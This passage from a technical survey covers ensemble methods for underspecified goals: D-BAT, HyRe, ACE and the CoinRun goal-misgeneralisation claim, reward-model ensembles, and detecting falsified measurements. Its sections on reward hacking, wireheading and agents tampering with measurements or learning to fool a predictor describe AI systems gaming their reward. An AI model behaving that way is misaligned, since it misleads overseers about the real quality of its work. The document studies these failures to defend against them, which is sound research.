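### Reweighting or averaging the members

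A developer with only a few labels may not want to discard a head for good. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all members and give member $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where $L_k$ is its total loss on the new labels. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, one contested label gives two heads weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If five labels all favour the same head, its weight rises above 0.99.

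Counting mistakes limits the effect of a wrong label: it multiplies a head's weight by 0.37 relative to the others. With cross-entropy, a wrong label would divide a head's relative weight by 10,000 if the head had given that label a probability of 0.01%.

With two confident heads, the weighted average gives the heavier head's answer, so reweighting changes only the reported confidence. With more heads, the average can produce new rules, but it cannot rebuild $b$ from $a$, "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$" because the weights cannot be negative. To match $b$ on both $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$" would each need more than half of the total weight, which is impossible.

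Plain averaging needs no labels. Pagliardini and colleagues report results for both the better of two D-BAT models, chosen with labelled validation data, and the average of the two. The entries are accuracies in per cent, and "mismatched" means the unlabelled data differed from the test data.

| Dataset | Better D-BAT model | Average of both | Average of two ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.7 | 87.5 | 85.8 |
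| Camelyon17 | 93.1 | 91.9 | 80.9 |
| Camelyon17, mismatched | 88.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| Office-Home | 51.1 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| Office-Home, mismatched | 51.7 | 54.5 | 53.9 |

Choosing one model was better than averaging by 1 to 3 points on Waterbirds and Camelyon17, where one model presumably depended much less on a shortcut. Averaging was better on Office-Home, which has no single obvious shortcut. When two models disagree on an input, their average follows the more confident one, which may not be the one that learned the intended rule.

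### Answering only when the members agree

An ensemble can also decline to answer when its members disagree. If one member is the intended hypothesis, every unanimous answer is correct, even if nobody knows which member that is. Abstaining can work even when choosing a single member fails. For example, if the intended hypothesis is $b$, neither "$a$ or $b$" nor "$a$ and $b$" is the right head to choose, but the two agree only on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where both give the same answer as $b$.

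Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT makes an ensemble uncertain about images unlike its training data. They trained pairs of small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using the other digits as unlabelled data. They then created images of the form $t \cdot \text{one} + (1-t) \cdot \text{zero}$, with $t$ between −1 and 2. Only $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ give real digits. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes, while D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain about distorted images far from that boundary. Both kinds of ensemble were about 99% accurate on real digits.

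The D-BAT results varied considerably across 20 repetitions, because networks can learn to disagree in many ways. On average, the method raised uncertainty, but a developer with one ensemble could not rely on it to do so for a particular kind of image.

In the experiment with unfamiliar CIFAR-100 pictures, most D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7, so a system that answered only above that threshold would have declined most of the pictures. The results cover only unfamiliar pictures, so they do not show how many ordinary ones the same threshold would reject.

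The share of inputs the system refuses depends on the mix rate. If one head has learned the animal rule and the other the background rule, the system refuses every input on which the rules differ, which is a tenth of the inputs at a mix rate of 0.1 and half at 0.5. The share grows with more heads. Four heads that follow four independent, evenly balanced features agree on only one input in eight, so the system would refuse 87.5% of the inputs even if one of the heads were perfect.

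Someone has to deal with the refused inputs. If a system receives 10,000 pictures a day and refuses a tenth of them, a person who takes 30 seconds per picture needs more than eight hours to review each day's refusals. But these are the inputs whose labels developers can use to choose between the heads. After labeling the first few dozen, the developers could probably choose a head, and the system could stop refusing inputs.

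Refusing is not always possible, since a moving vehicle has to do something. A more general rule is to take only actions that are acceptable under every hypothesis in the ensemble. In CoinRun, an agent unsure whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level could go to both. This rule works only if some action is acceptable under all the hypotheses, and it does not protect against mistakes that all the members share.

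### Whether the judge knows the answer

All of these methods except averaging and abstaining depend on someone who can recognise the intended answer. Most people can tell cows from camels, but few can recognise tumour tissue in a microscope image. Tamkin and colleagues point out that active learning needs labels with few errors, and that using experts to supply them may raise the cost of each label. A judge who is right half the time adds no information, and one who is right 60% of the time needs about 65 labels to choose correctly with 95% probability, even if one head is perfect and the errors are independent.

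Inputs on which the heads disagree may also be harder than average for people to label. Two heads can disagree because a picture combines clear features in an unusual way, but also because it is blurred or ambiguous. In the second case, active querying would send the judge the pictures they are least able to label reliably.

A more serious problem arises if one head has learned to predict the judge's answers and another predicts the truth. The two heads differ only on inputs the judge gets wrong, and there the judge's label always matches the first head. Active querying looks for these inputs, so it chooses the wrong head after one label. Random querying chooses the wrong head too, but the heads stay tied until the sample includes one of the judge's mistakes. If the judge is wrong on 10% of all inputs, 16 random labels have an 81% chance of including at least one mistake.

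The measurement-tampering task shows how this could happen. One hypothesis is "the outcome is good" and the other is "the measurements look good". A judge who sees only the measurements will label a successful falsification as good and so choose the head that follows the measurements. Adding judges who see the same evidence does not help if they all draw the same conclusion.

Better evidence would help developers choose among the predictors. A hospital can check a diagnosis against a later test, and developers can inspect some outcomes directly instead of relying on the measurements. A few such checks may be enough if they are made on inputs where the predictors disagree.

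If developers know how a shortcut fails, they can choose the intended head without labeling any examples. In the tampering task, falsification only ever makes a bad outcome look good. So if the heads have learned the two hypotheses, the one that predicts "bad" on inputs where the two heads disagree must be the one that follows the outcome. This works only because the developers already knew what kind of deception to expect.

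## Concept extrapolation and the CoinRun claim

ACE grew out of a broader proposal by Stuart Armstrong, formerly a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong expects AI systems to face situations for which nobody has defined their goals, and wants them to work out how their goals might extend to those situations. In 2023 his company, Aligned AI, announced that an agent trained with ACE had done this in a video game called CoinRun.

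### Model splintering

People define a goal with concepts that work in a certain range of situations. Outside that range, the concepts may no longer have one clear meaning, which Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. He gave temperature as an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview by Daniel Filan. The everyday notion of hot and cold has split into two concepts, a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy and the way warmth feels to a person. Other concepts have one clear successor, as energy did when relativity replaced Newtonian physics.

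Concept extrapolation means carrying a concept across such a break. Value extrapolation is the special case where the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward. Armstrong considers it the centre of the alignment problem. As a system becomes more capable, its model of the world changes, and he expects disaster if its goals keep their old definitions.

Suppose developers train an AI on videos of happy people. It could learn to produce such videos or to make people happy. The first goal always fits the training data perfectly. Armstrong believes a system with a good model of the world would find the second goal soon afterwards, because human happiness explains the videos far better than, say, stock prices. If so, developers could define happiness by example and then rule out the first goal. He told Filan he had not proved this.

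Armstrong also thinks that producing the right candidate is harder than choosing it, much as Benoit and colleagues concluded about ensembles. *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes choosing by people's preferences about how their values should develop, such as consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. If several extensions remain, the system should follow a cautious mix of them. It would check with people at first, then continue without them once they could no longer give guidance. He called asking a human a stopgap for current systems and said it would ultimately fail.

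One cautious mix he mentioned adds the logarithms of the candidate values. Suppose plan A scores 10 under one goal and 0.1 under another, while plan B scores 4 under both. Adding the scores directly puts A ahead, 10.1 to 8. Adding their natural logarithms gives A 0 and B 2.77, so the system chooses B and avoids the plan that is nearly worthless under one of the goals.

### A formal definition

Armstrong's formal version describes a world model as $M = (F, E, Q)$. $F$ is a set of features, $E$ the set of environments in which the model applies, and $Q$ a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. A refined model $M^*$ distinguishes more environments. For the new environments that correspond to old ones, a map $q$ gives the old description by ignoring the added detail. A new reward $R^*$ is a valid extension of the old reward $R$ if

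$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

for each of these environments $e$. The reward has splintered if several natural extensions meet this condition but differ noticeably elsewhere.

In the two-feature example, the old model contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, with rewards 0 and 1. The new model adds $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Both $a$ and $b$ are valid extensions, and so is every mixture $\alpha a + (1-\alpha) b$.

Without the word "natural", any added detail would splinter every reward, because some artificial rule could always treat the new case differently. Armstrong told Filan that it was easy to construct examples where extrapolation succeeds and examples where it fails, and that he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool.

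### Relation to out-of-distribution generalization

An input is out of distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A concept splinters if the change leaves it with more than one natural extension. A car in a colour absent from training is out of distribution but still clearly a car, whereas a cow in the desert splinters the label "cow" for a system that has seen cows only on grass.

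Work on out-of-distribution generalization usually takes the correct answer as given and tries to train one predictor that finds it. Concept extrapolation allows that the training data may not determine the answer, so the system should produce several candidates. The boundary between the two is blurred, and Armstrong places the repainted car and a revolution in physics on one continuum.

Daniels and colleagues define concept extrapolation more narrowly. Given labelled source data and unlabelled target data, the task is to find parameters $\theta$ that minimise the error

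$$\epsilon_T^C(\theta) = \Pr_T\left[C(x) \ne \arg\max_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $C$ is the intended human concept. Domain adaptation has the same ingredients and the same aim. The definition also assumes that $C$ has a definite answer for every target input, whereas Armstrong denies that human values have a true essence waiting to be found. It covers the cow in the desert but leaves out concepts like temperature, for which people must decide what they now mean.

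### Filan's objections

Filan pointed out that the world constantly reaches conditions it has never been in. The Bitcoin blockchain, for instance, gets longer almost every day. "Keep my bank balance high" and "keep it high until the chain reaches a certain length, then keep it low" fit all past evidence equally well if the chain has not yet reached that length. Once it does, the two goals are opposites, so a cautious mix of them leaves no goal to pursue.

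Armstrong agreed that splintering happens all the time and that cautious mixing does not work for directly opposed goals. But he would ignore a reversal that no evidence supported, just as people ignore similar puzzles about induction. He also argued that arbitrary changes tend to cancel out. For example, if human life has no value from tomorrow under one candidate goal and twice its present value under another, the average is its present value.

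Filan replied that a value $V$ and its reversal $-V$ average to zero. They do if both have equal weight. If the unreversed value has weight $p$, the average is

$$pV + (1-p)(-V) = (2p-1)V,$$

which ranks outcomes exactly as $V$ does whenever $p$ is above one half. The method therefore needs a prior that favours the unreversed value, as Filan suggested. Armstrong would base it partly on simplicity, but mainly on the observation that human values rarely reverse for no reason and that most people would not want them to. This is a reasonable answer for the blockchain, though it relies on knowledge of human values that someone has to build into the system. It is less help with a new condition that might really matter.

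Filan also doubted that lessons from simple image classifiers would carry over to very advanced AI. Armstrong answered that he was using classifiers to develop a theory, and that only a solid theory would justify using the method on a powerful system.

He illustrated one insight from this work with a dataset of stacked digits, in which every picture shows two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label. If the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, the useful distinction is between left and right. The unlabelled data thus determine which features to distinguish, as in the second definition of Lee and colleagues.

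### Aligned AI and HappyFaces

Armstrong founded Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman, who had also done research on AI safety at Oxford. According to Fortune (2023), they met while she was living in San Francisco. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes the company as a benefit corporation and dates its launch to February 2022. The company planned to start by selling alignment services for limited AI systems, so that the methods would be widely used before anyone built a much more powerful one. To explain why they formed a business, Gorman recalled that Armstrong expected DeepMind and OpenAI to adopt alignment research, and that she had asked him what everybody else would do.

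Armstrong announced the company in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022), and some readers were sceptical. One, who had followed his work for years, complained that the announcement promised a way to align AI without explaining what was new. Armstrong replied that the problem was central to alignment and that he and his collaborators had generated some key concepts.

Another reader asked how he would know that he had solved value extrapolation. He compared the task to planning a Moon landing, where engineers can test the parts and look for flaws in the plan before anyone flies. He said his evidence would include success in situations that can be tested completely, strong theory for extreme ones, and failed attempts to break the method. The reader replied that most of these conditions were familiar and doubted that the theoretical ones could be met.

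*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces the company's HappyFaces test, a small model of wireheading, in which a system manipulates the measure of success instead of achieving the goal. In the labelled pictures, the word written across each face always matches the expression, so an AI rewarded for happy pictures could write "HAPPY" on an unsmiling face.

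Entrants must train two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without knowing which of the four combinations an unlabelled picture shows. Aligned AI's own methods scored an average of 0.903 over the test's range of mix rates.

A commenter objected that the test resembled clustering more than out-of-distribution generalization. An algorithm could produce both classifiers without any concept of a smile. It could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, then use the labelled data to identify the two groups in which face and word match. Combining each matching group with one of the mismatched groups gives one classifier, and swapping the mismatched groups gives the other.

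Aligned AI replied that the test modelled a tool for monitoring systems already in use, to help engineers when features stop occurring together. That is a sensible purpose, but clustering works only after the system has received enough mismatched pictures. The company said it ultimately wanted a method that could detect the ambiguity from a single picture.

### The CoinRun problem

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the far left and has to avoid lava and monsters. A level ends if the agent hits an obstacle or after 1,000 time steps, and the agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin. Researchers at OpenAI built the game in 2018 to test whether agents could cope with new levels.

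Langosco and colleagues later used CoinRun to study the goals agents learn. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level often ignored it when it was elsewhere.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, take their definition of goal misgeneralization from that work. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $\mathcal{E}$ the training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ the new levels, and let $\pi^R$ be a policy that maximises $R$. An agent with policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes if there is another reward $R'$ such that

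$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \quad \text{on } \mathcal{E},$$

$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \quad \text{on } \mathcal{E}'.$$

The agent must still be competent on the new levels. An agent that falls into the lava has lost its ability to play, which is a different failure. In CoinRun, $R$ is 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and $R'$ is 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end of the level.

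### How the ACE agent learned

DivDis, D-BAT and the published version of ACE train classifiers. For CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues used ACE to learn reward functions and then trained an agent on the result. They believed that nobody had applied this kind of diversification to reinforcement learning before. The procedure had five steps:

1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and recorded which situations earned a reward. Each record held the last two images, so that it showed movement, and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action.
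2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared these unlabelled records with the earlier ones and produced two candidate rewards, $R_0$ and $R_1$. The first corresponded to going right and the second to getting the coin.
4. A person could look at two pictures, one typical of a high score under each candidate, and choose the correct one. In the reported experiment, this was $R_1$.
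5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of $R_1$ as the reward.

A second version, the "prudent" agent, maximised the average of the two rewards, $(R_0 + R_1)/2$, without a human choosing between them. If the estimates are accurate, it earns half a point for reaching either goal and a full point for reaching both. This is less cautious than adding logarithms, which would give no credit for reaching only one goal. Both methods work in CoinRun because its two goals are compatible. If the second candidate had been "avoid the coin", averaging would have cancelled the reward for getting the coin.

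### The scores

Armstrong and colleagues compared these agents with a standard agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels with the coin on the right. Their baseline did no learning and chose at random among three ways of moving right. The test used 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

| Agent | What it had beyond the original training | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
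|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | nothing | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE agent | both candidate rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent | both candidates and a human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

An agent that always moves right often touches the coin in passing, so the standard agent's 59.13% doesn't show that it was looking for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the standard agent's small lead over the baseline to skill at avoiding lava and monsters. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin. In another, with monsters near the coin, the standard agent stayed on the left while the ACE agent went straight to the coin.

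Chance variation between levels cannot explain the results, because the standard error of a score over 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 percentage points. Variation between training runs might matter more, but the paper gives only one score per agent. The two levels are also selected examples. Still, getting better at going right would not explain why an agent turns back, so ACE probably did change the agent's goal.

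Armstrong and colleagues call the improvement more than fourfold because 16.20 is more than four times 3.63. A direct comparison shows a smaller improvement, with the share of levels in which the agent missed the coin falling by about a third, from 40.87% to 28.30%.

They did not report how well an agent would do if it trained on moved coins with the true reward. If such an agent scored 75%, ACE would have closed about four fifths of the gap between it and the standard agent. If it scored 95%, ACE would have closed about a third. Without that figure, we can't tell how many of ACE's remaining failures came from a wrong goal and how many from poor play.

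### What "solving" meant

The paper's subtitle is *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, and its introduction states that the problem is solvable. Aligned AI went further in a press release, claiming to be the first to surpass the benchmark and predicting benefits for self-driving cars, robots and language models. But the benchmark has no agreed passing score, and the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

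The claim that the agent used no new reward information is true of the prudent agent, which scored 65.42%, but the agent that scored 71.70% depended on a person to identify the correct reward. The press release did not indicate this and compared the agent's achievement to what a human would do unaided.

The news coverage, too, left out the human choice of goal. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, described ACE as checking each candidate goal against the new data until it found one that fit. Such a check was impossible on levels without rewards, because both goals are compatible with a coin in any position. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that the agent would eventually make the choice itself, but they left this to later papers.

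Kahn also reported that ACE needed 50 examples with moved coins. Each example was a level from which the agent could save up to 50 time steps, so ACE may have had as many as 2,500 observations. The agent then practised for 100,000 time steps on levels of the same kind. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples and that the company wanted to need none. Without examples, a system would have to recognise the ambiguity the first time it arose. Kahn compares this with the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, when waiting to collect 25 examples would have been useless.

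The experimenters also contributed by moving only the coin, so the unlabelled levels separated exactly the two goals they had in mind. If the wall at the end of the level had also moved, "go right" and "go to the wall" might have required different actions, and two candidates would have been too few. Armstrong acknowledged this kind of dependence on human choices in the AXRP interview, where he said that the number two in the smiling faces example reflected a human judgement about which features matter.

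Armstrong and colleagues called ACE proprietary and did not publish its loss function or how it selected the pictures for the human judge. They also did not report how many of the saved images showed the agent reaching a coin. If the agent reached coins about as often as the baseline, it did so at most 28 times in 2,500 time steps, or roughly 1%. Such rare disagreements are hard for the published methods, so it would be useful to know how ACE handled them.

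Other researchers could not have repeated the experiment from the paper alone, and no independent replication seems to exist. The 59% that Kahn attributed to the best previous software was the score of the company's own standard agent. Armstrong and colleagues noted that this score differed considerably from the figures of Langosco and colleagues, who had used a different baseline. But a member of Langosco's team told Armstrong's team that its scoring was reasonable.

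The experiment is therefore promising evidence from a single game. It shows that unlabelled experience can help an agent recover a goal it could not identify from its training rewards, at least when people have arranged for two goals to require different behaviour and can recognise the right one. In their conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues called success in one environment a good start but suggested that ACE could scale to a full solution.

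### From CoinRun to the 2025 paper

At the time of the CoinRun announcement, Aligned AI had just raised $730,000 from private investors at a valuation of $24 million, according to Kahn. It had applied for a patent on ACE. The company was also working on language models, and had an open-source program for detecting attempts to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards, as well as tools for measuring and reducing gender bias.

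Daniels and colleagues published a full description of an ACE algorithm in September 2025. The first author, Oliver Daniels of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had been involved with Aligned AI from early on. In March 2022, Armstrong's *We’re Aligned AI, AMA* listed him, as Oliver Daniels-Koch, among the people who might answer questions for the company. The 2025 paper describes ACE as "patent pending" and acknowledges partial funding from Aligned AI and a grant from the US National Institute on Aging. The financial interest is a reason to want independent tests, which the published loss and settings now make much easier.

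The claims had become narrower. Daniels and colleagues restrict the experiments to image and text classifiers with two possible labels, and none of the experiments trains an agent to play a game. They distinguish concept extrapolation from what they call diverse generalization, which means learning one predictor for each concept that fits the source data. The combined error for $F$ predictors is

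$$\epsilon_T^{\mathcal{C}}(\boldsymbol{\theta}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \Pr_T\left[C_{\pi(i)}(x) \ne \arg\max_y p_{\theta_i}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the concept that predictor $i$ has learned. A low error means that the intended concept is among the candidates, and someone still has to pick it out with a few labels. The CoinRun paper had presented both stages together as a solution.

Daniels and colleagues claim only "significant progress towards overcoming underspecification". They also tested ACE on detecting falsified measurements, where it did well but did not beat the best existing method. Since the CoinRun paper did not disclose its algorithm, readers cannot tell whether the 2025 loss produced the 71.70% score.

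The paper lists Aligned AI as the affiliation of both Armstrong and Gorman, so the company was evidently still involved in this research in September 2025.

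## Reward models and learned goals

A reward model is a network trained on human judgements to score an AI system's behaviour. Developers use the scores to train or steer the system. Several reward models can fit the same judgements equally well, just as several classifiers can fit the same labels. With a reward model, however, an optimiser also searches for behaviour with high scores, including behaviour that the model scores highly by mistake.

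### Scores and optimisers

Most reward models for language models learn from pairs of responses to one prompt $x$, where a person has marked the better response. A reward function $r$ predicts that the person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 predict an 88% preference for the first item, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Two reward functions can therefore assign different scores to every item and still rank every pair the same way. To apply DivDis, D-BAT or ACE to reward models, developers could treat each pair as an input and "the first is better" as the label. The mix rate is then the share of pairs that two reward functions rank differently.

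The simplest optimiser is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives its top score to one response in 1,000. At least one such mistake has about a 6% chance of appearing among 64 responses and is almost certain to appear among 12,500. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of failure, because the optimiser selects the rare inputs on which the reward model is wrong.

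Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further and changes the language model itself, which is called the policy in this setting. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training and the second term penalises moving away from it. As $\pi$ changes, so do the responses that the reward model has to score. Unlabelled responses collected beforehand become outdated, and reward heads trained to disagree on them may agree on whatever the policy produces later.

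In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models disagree. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in the random seed, then trained five reward models from each. On held-out data like the training data, the accuracies of the 25 models had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less on most tasks. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue. During RLHF on summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less similar, especially when $\lambda$ was small.

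### Averaging and caution

The usual remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining them: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies each method to three invented responses, using one half as the multiple.

| Response | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
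|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −0.33 |
| B | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 1.56 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4 | 4.00 |

One model's high score for A is enough to raise A's mean above B's, while the other two rules rank B higher. If all three models overrate a bad response, C, every rule still selects it.

Taking the minimum depends on the ensemble containing a good member, but nobody has to identify it. If the intended reward function is in the ensemble and all scores share a scale, the minimum can never exceed the intended reward. This resembles a classifier that answers only when its members agree, and it has a similar drawback, because each additional member can lower the score of a good response. Without a shared scale, one member can determine the minimum alone, for example if its scores for a prompt are all 100 points lower than the others'. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore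 added a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, both to label the training pairs and to score the final responses. They trained five smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Neither of the two cautious rules led to overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality falls. Averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to it when the labels were noisy.

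In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough for them, but a single reward model needed 0.2 and performed noticeably worse as a result.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion using preferences from real people. Ensembles helped, but the reward models in any of them could still share errors, which RLHF amplified. For the largest reward models they combined, summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretrained network, and 90% with five from separate pretraining runs.

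In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data contained a list. After RLHF against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses contained one. Summaries became twice as long. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which presumably reduced the chance of factual errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how far the new responses are from the training data. Ensembles tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples, but far from the training data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way, as with models that differ only in random seed. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models to disagree on the policy's outputs. Doing so might have produced a reward model that gave no extra credit for lists, since the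 human data could be fit without it, but the models could just as well have disagreed about some irrelevant feature.

Using more varied models does not reliably solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with a reward based on how strongly four evaluators endorsed each solution. One evaluator was the model itself, and the others were frozen models from three other developers. Accuracy improved at first but later declined while the reward kept rising. The experiment averaged the four evaluations, so it does not rule out that using the lowest one would work better.

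The ensemble's size and compute use also matter less than its members' errors. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on one network performed about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025), however, cites a comparison in which small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors) better than linear heads did.

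*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trains three reward models on resampled data and uses their disagreement only as a warning that a response is unfamiliar. It also reports that keeping a policy closer to its starting point in the first stage of training can make reward hacking worse in the next, contrary to the assumption that this is safer.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs did not prevent reward hacking in counselling and creative writing. Retraining barely changed the model's accuracy on the usual test, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A method that found bad patterns during training and added penalties for them worked better, but it can act only after a pattern has appeared, and the main experiments covered one task at a time.

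### Reweighting reward heads with HyRe

HyRe, the hypothesis-reweighting method that Lee and colleagues published in December 2024, is closer to diversify-then-disambiguate. It keeps every head but gives less weight to those that make more mistakes on a few new labels. In the reward-model version, the heads are 100 small additions to a pretrained reward model, all trained on the same preference data. The new labels are preferences from a particular user or task, and the weighted average of the heads' outputs is the score for a new response.

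Each head adds its output to that of a small network with fixed random weights. This, rather than a disagreement loss, keeps the heads different where the training data do not determine the answer. The 100 heads add 550,000 parameters to a reward model with two billion. Reweighting the heads takes one pass over the labelled pairs.

Lee and colleagues trained the heads on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested them on 32 datasets from four collections. The table shows accuracy on one of these collections, RewardBench, for two sizes of reward model. For the last two rows, the researchers used the test labels, so these results show what the heads could achieve with perfect selection.

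| Reward model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without the heads | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Heads with equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 labelled pair | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 labelled pairs | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 labelled pairs | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best single head | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Best weights | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The smaller model needed five labelled pairs per target dataset to get back to its original accuracy, and ten to gain 1.3 points. One RewardBench analysis had 21 datasets, which would require 105 pairs at five each, while the original model used none. The best single head was more accurate than the ensemble reweighted with ten pairs, so the ensemble contained better reward functions than the reweighting found.

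HyRe also does not settle on one hypothesis. After 20 labelled pairs, the weights were as spread out as if 43 of the 100 heads had equal weight and the rest had none. Active selection helped little in another test, where 40 pairs chosen using the ensemble's uncertainty gave 89.8% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for random pairs.

A test with two conflicting aims shows more clearly what the heads learned. One dataset rewards helpful answers and the other rewards harmless ones. Random guessing would be right half the time.

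| Reward model | Accuracy on "helpful" | Accuracy on "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Heads with equal weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| HyRe with "helpful" examples | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| HyRe with "harmless" examples | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on "helpful" | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on "harmless" | 32.1% | 73.3% |

With harmless examples, HyRe gained about seven points on that dataset but remained almost 16 points below a reward model fine-tuned for it. Reweighting evidently found no head, or mixture of heads, close to a good "harmless" reward function. Chance variation may not be enough to produce such a function. Ten responses to one prompt have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so the counting argument against small ensembles applies to rewards too.

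HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally on four datasets with other kinds of shift, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads represent differences in people's preferences better than they represent structural changes in the inputs.

The evidence on optimisation is limited. When HyRe chose among existing summaries, a mild form of best-of-$n$ sampling, its win rate was 63.5% after 16 labelled examples, compared with 61.4% for equal weights and 50% for a random choice. This result does not show whether the reweighted reward would remain accurate if a policy were trained against it.

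### Detecting falsified measurements

The measurement-tampering test applies diverse predictors more directly to AI oversight, because the predictor has to tell real successes from falsified ones. If developers reward an agent whenever the measurements look good, they also reward successful tampering, so a predictor that can tell real success from tampering could provide a better reward.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. They scored each method by its AUC on equal numbers of real and fake successes. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, and both methods beat the simpler baselines.

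The best method, which probes a trained measurement predictor for evidence of tampering, reached 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within one point of it on the first dataset and fell further behind on the second. The benchmark's developers had reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the probing method. Daniels and colleagues suspect that random initialisation and data order explain the difference, and they warn against comparing their figures directly with the earlier ones.

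ACE achieved its result with less information. It did not use the measurements from cases where tampering was possible, or the fact that each case had several measurements. If an agent falsifies some measurements but not others, the contradiction can reveal the attempt. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against agents capable enough to never leave such contradictions. However, ACE had other advantages, including a bound that matched the known rate of tampering.

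The agents' behaviour was fixed in advance, so the test does not show whether an agent trained against the ACE predictor could learn to fool it. Experience with reward models suggests that an agent might, particularly if the developers used the predictor as a reward without updating it.

### Several policies for the same reward

Developers can also diversify the policy and leave the reward alone. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, proposed SMERL, which trains one network to carry out several policies. A variable $z$ selects the policy at the start of each episode. The training objective is

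$$\max\; I(\tau; z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } z.$$

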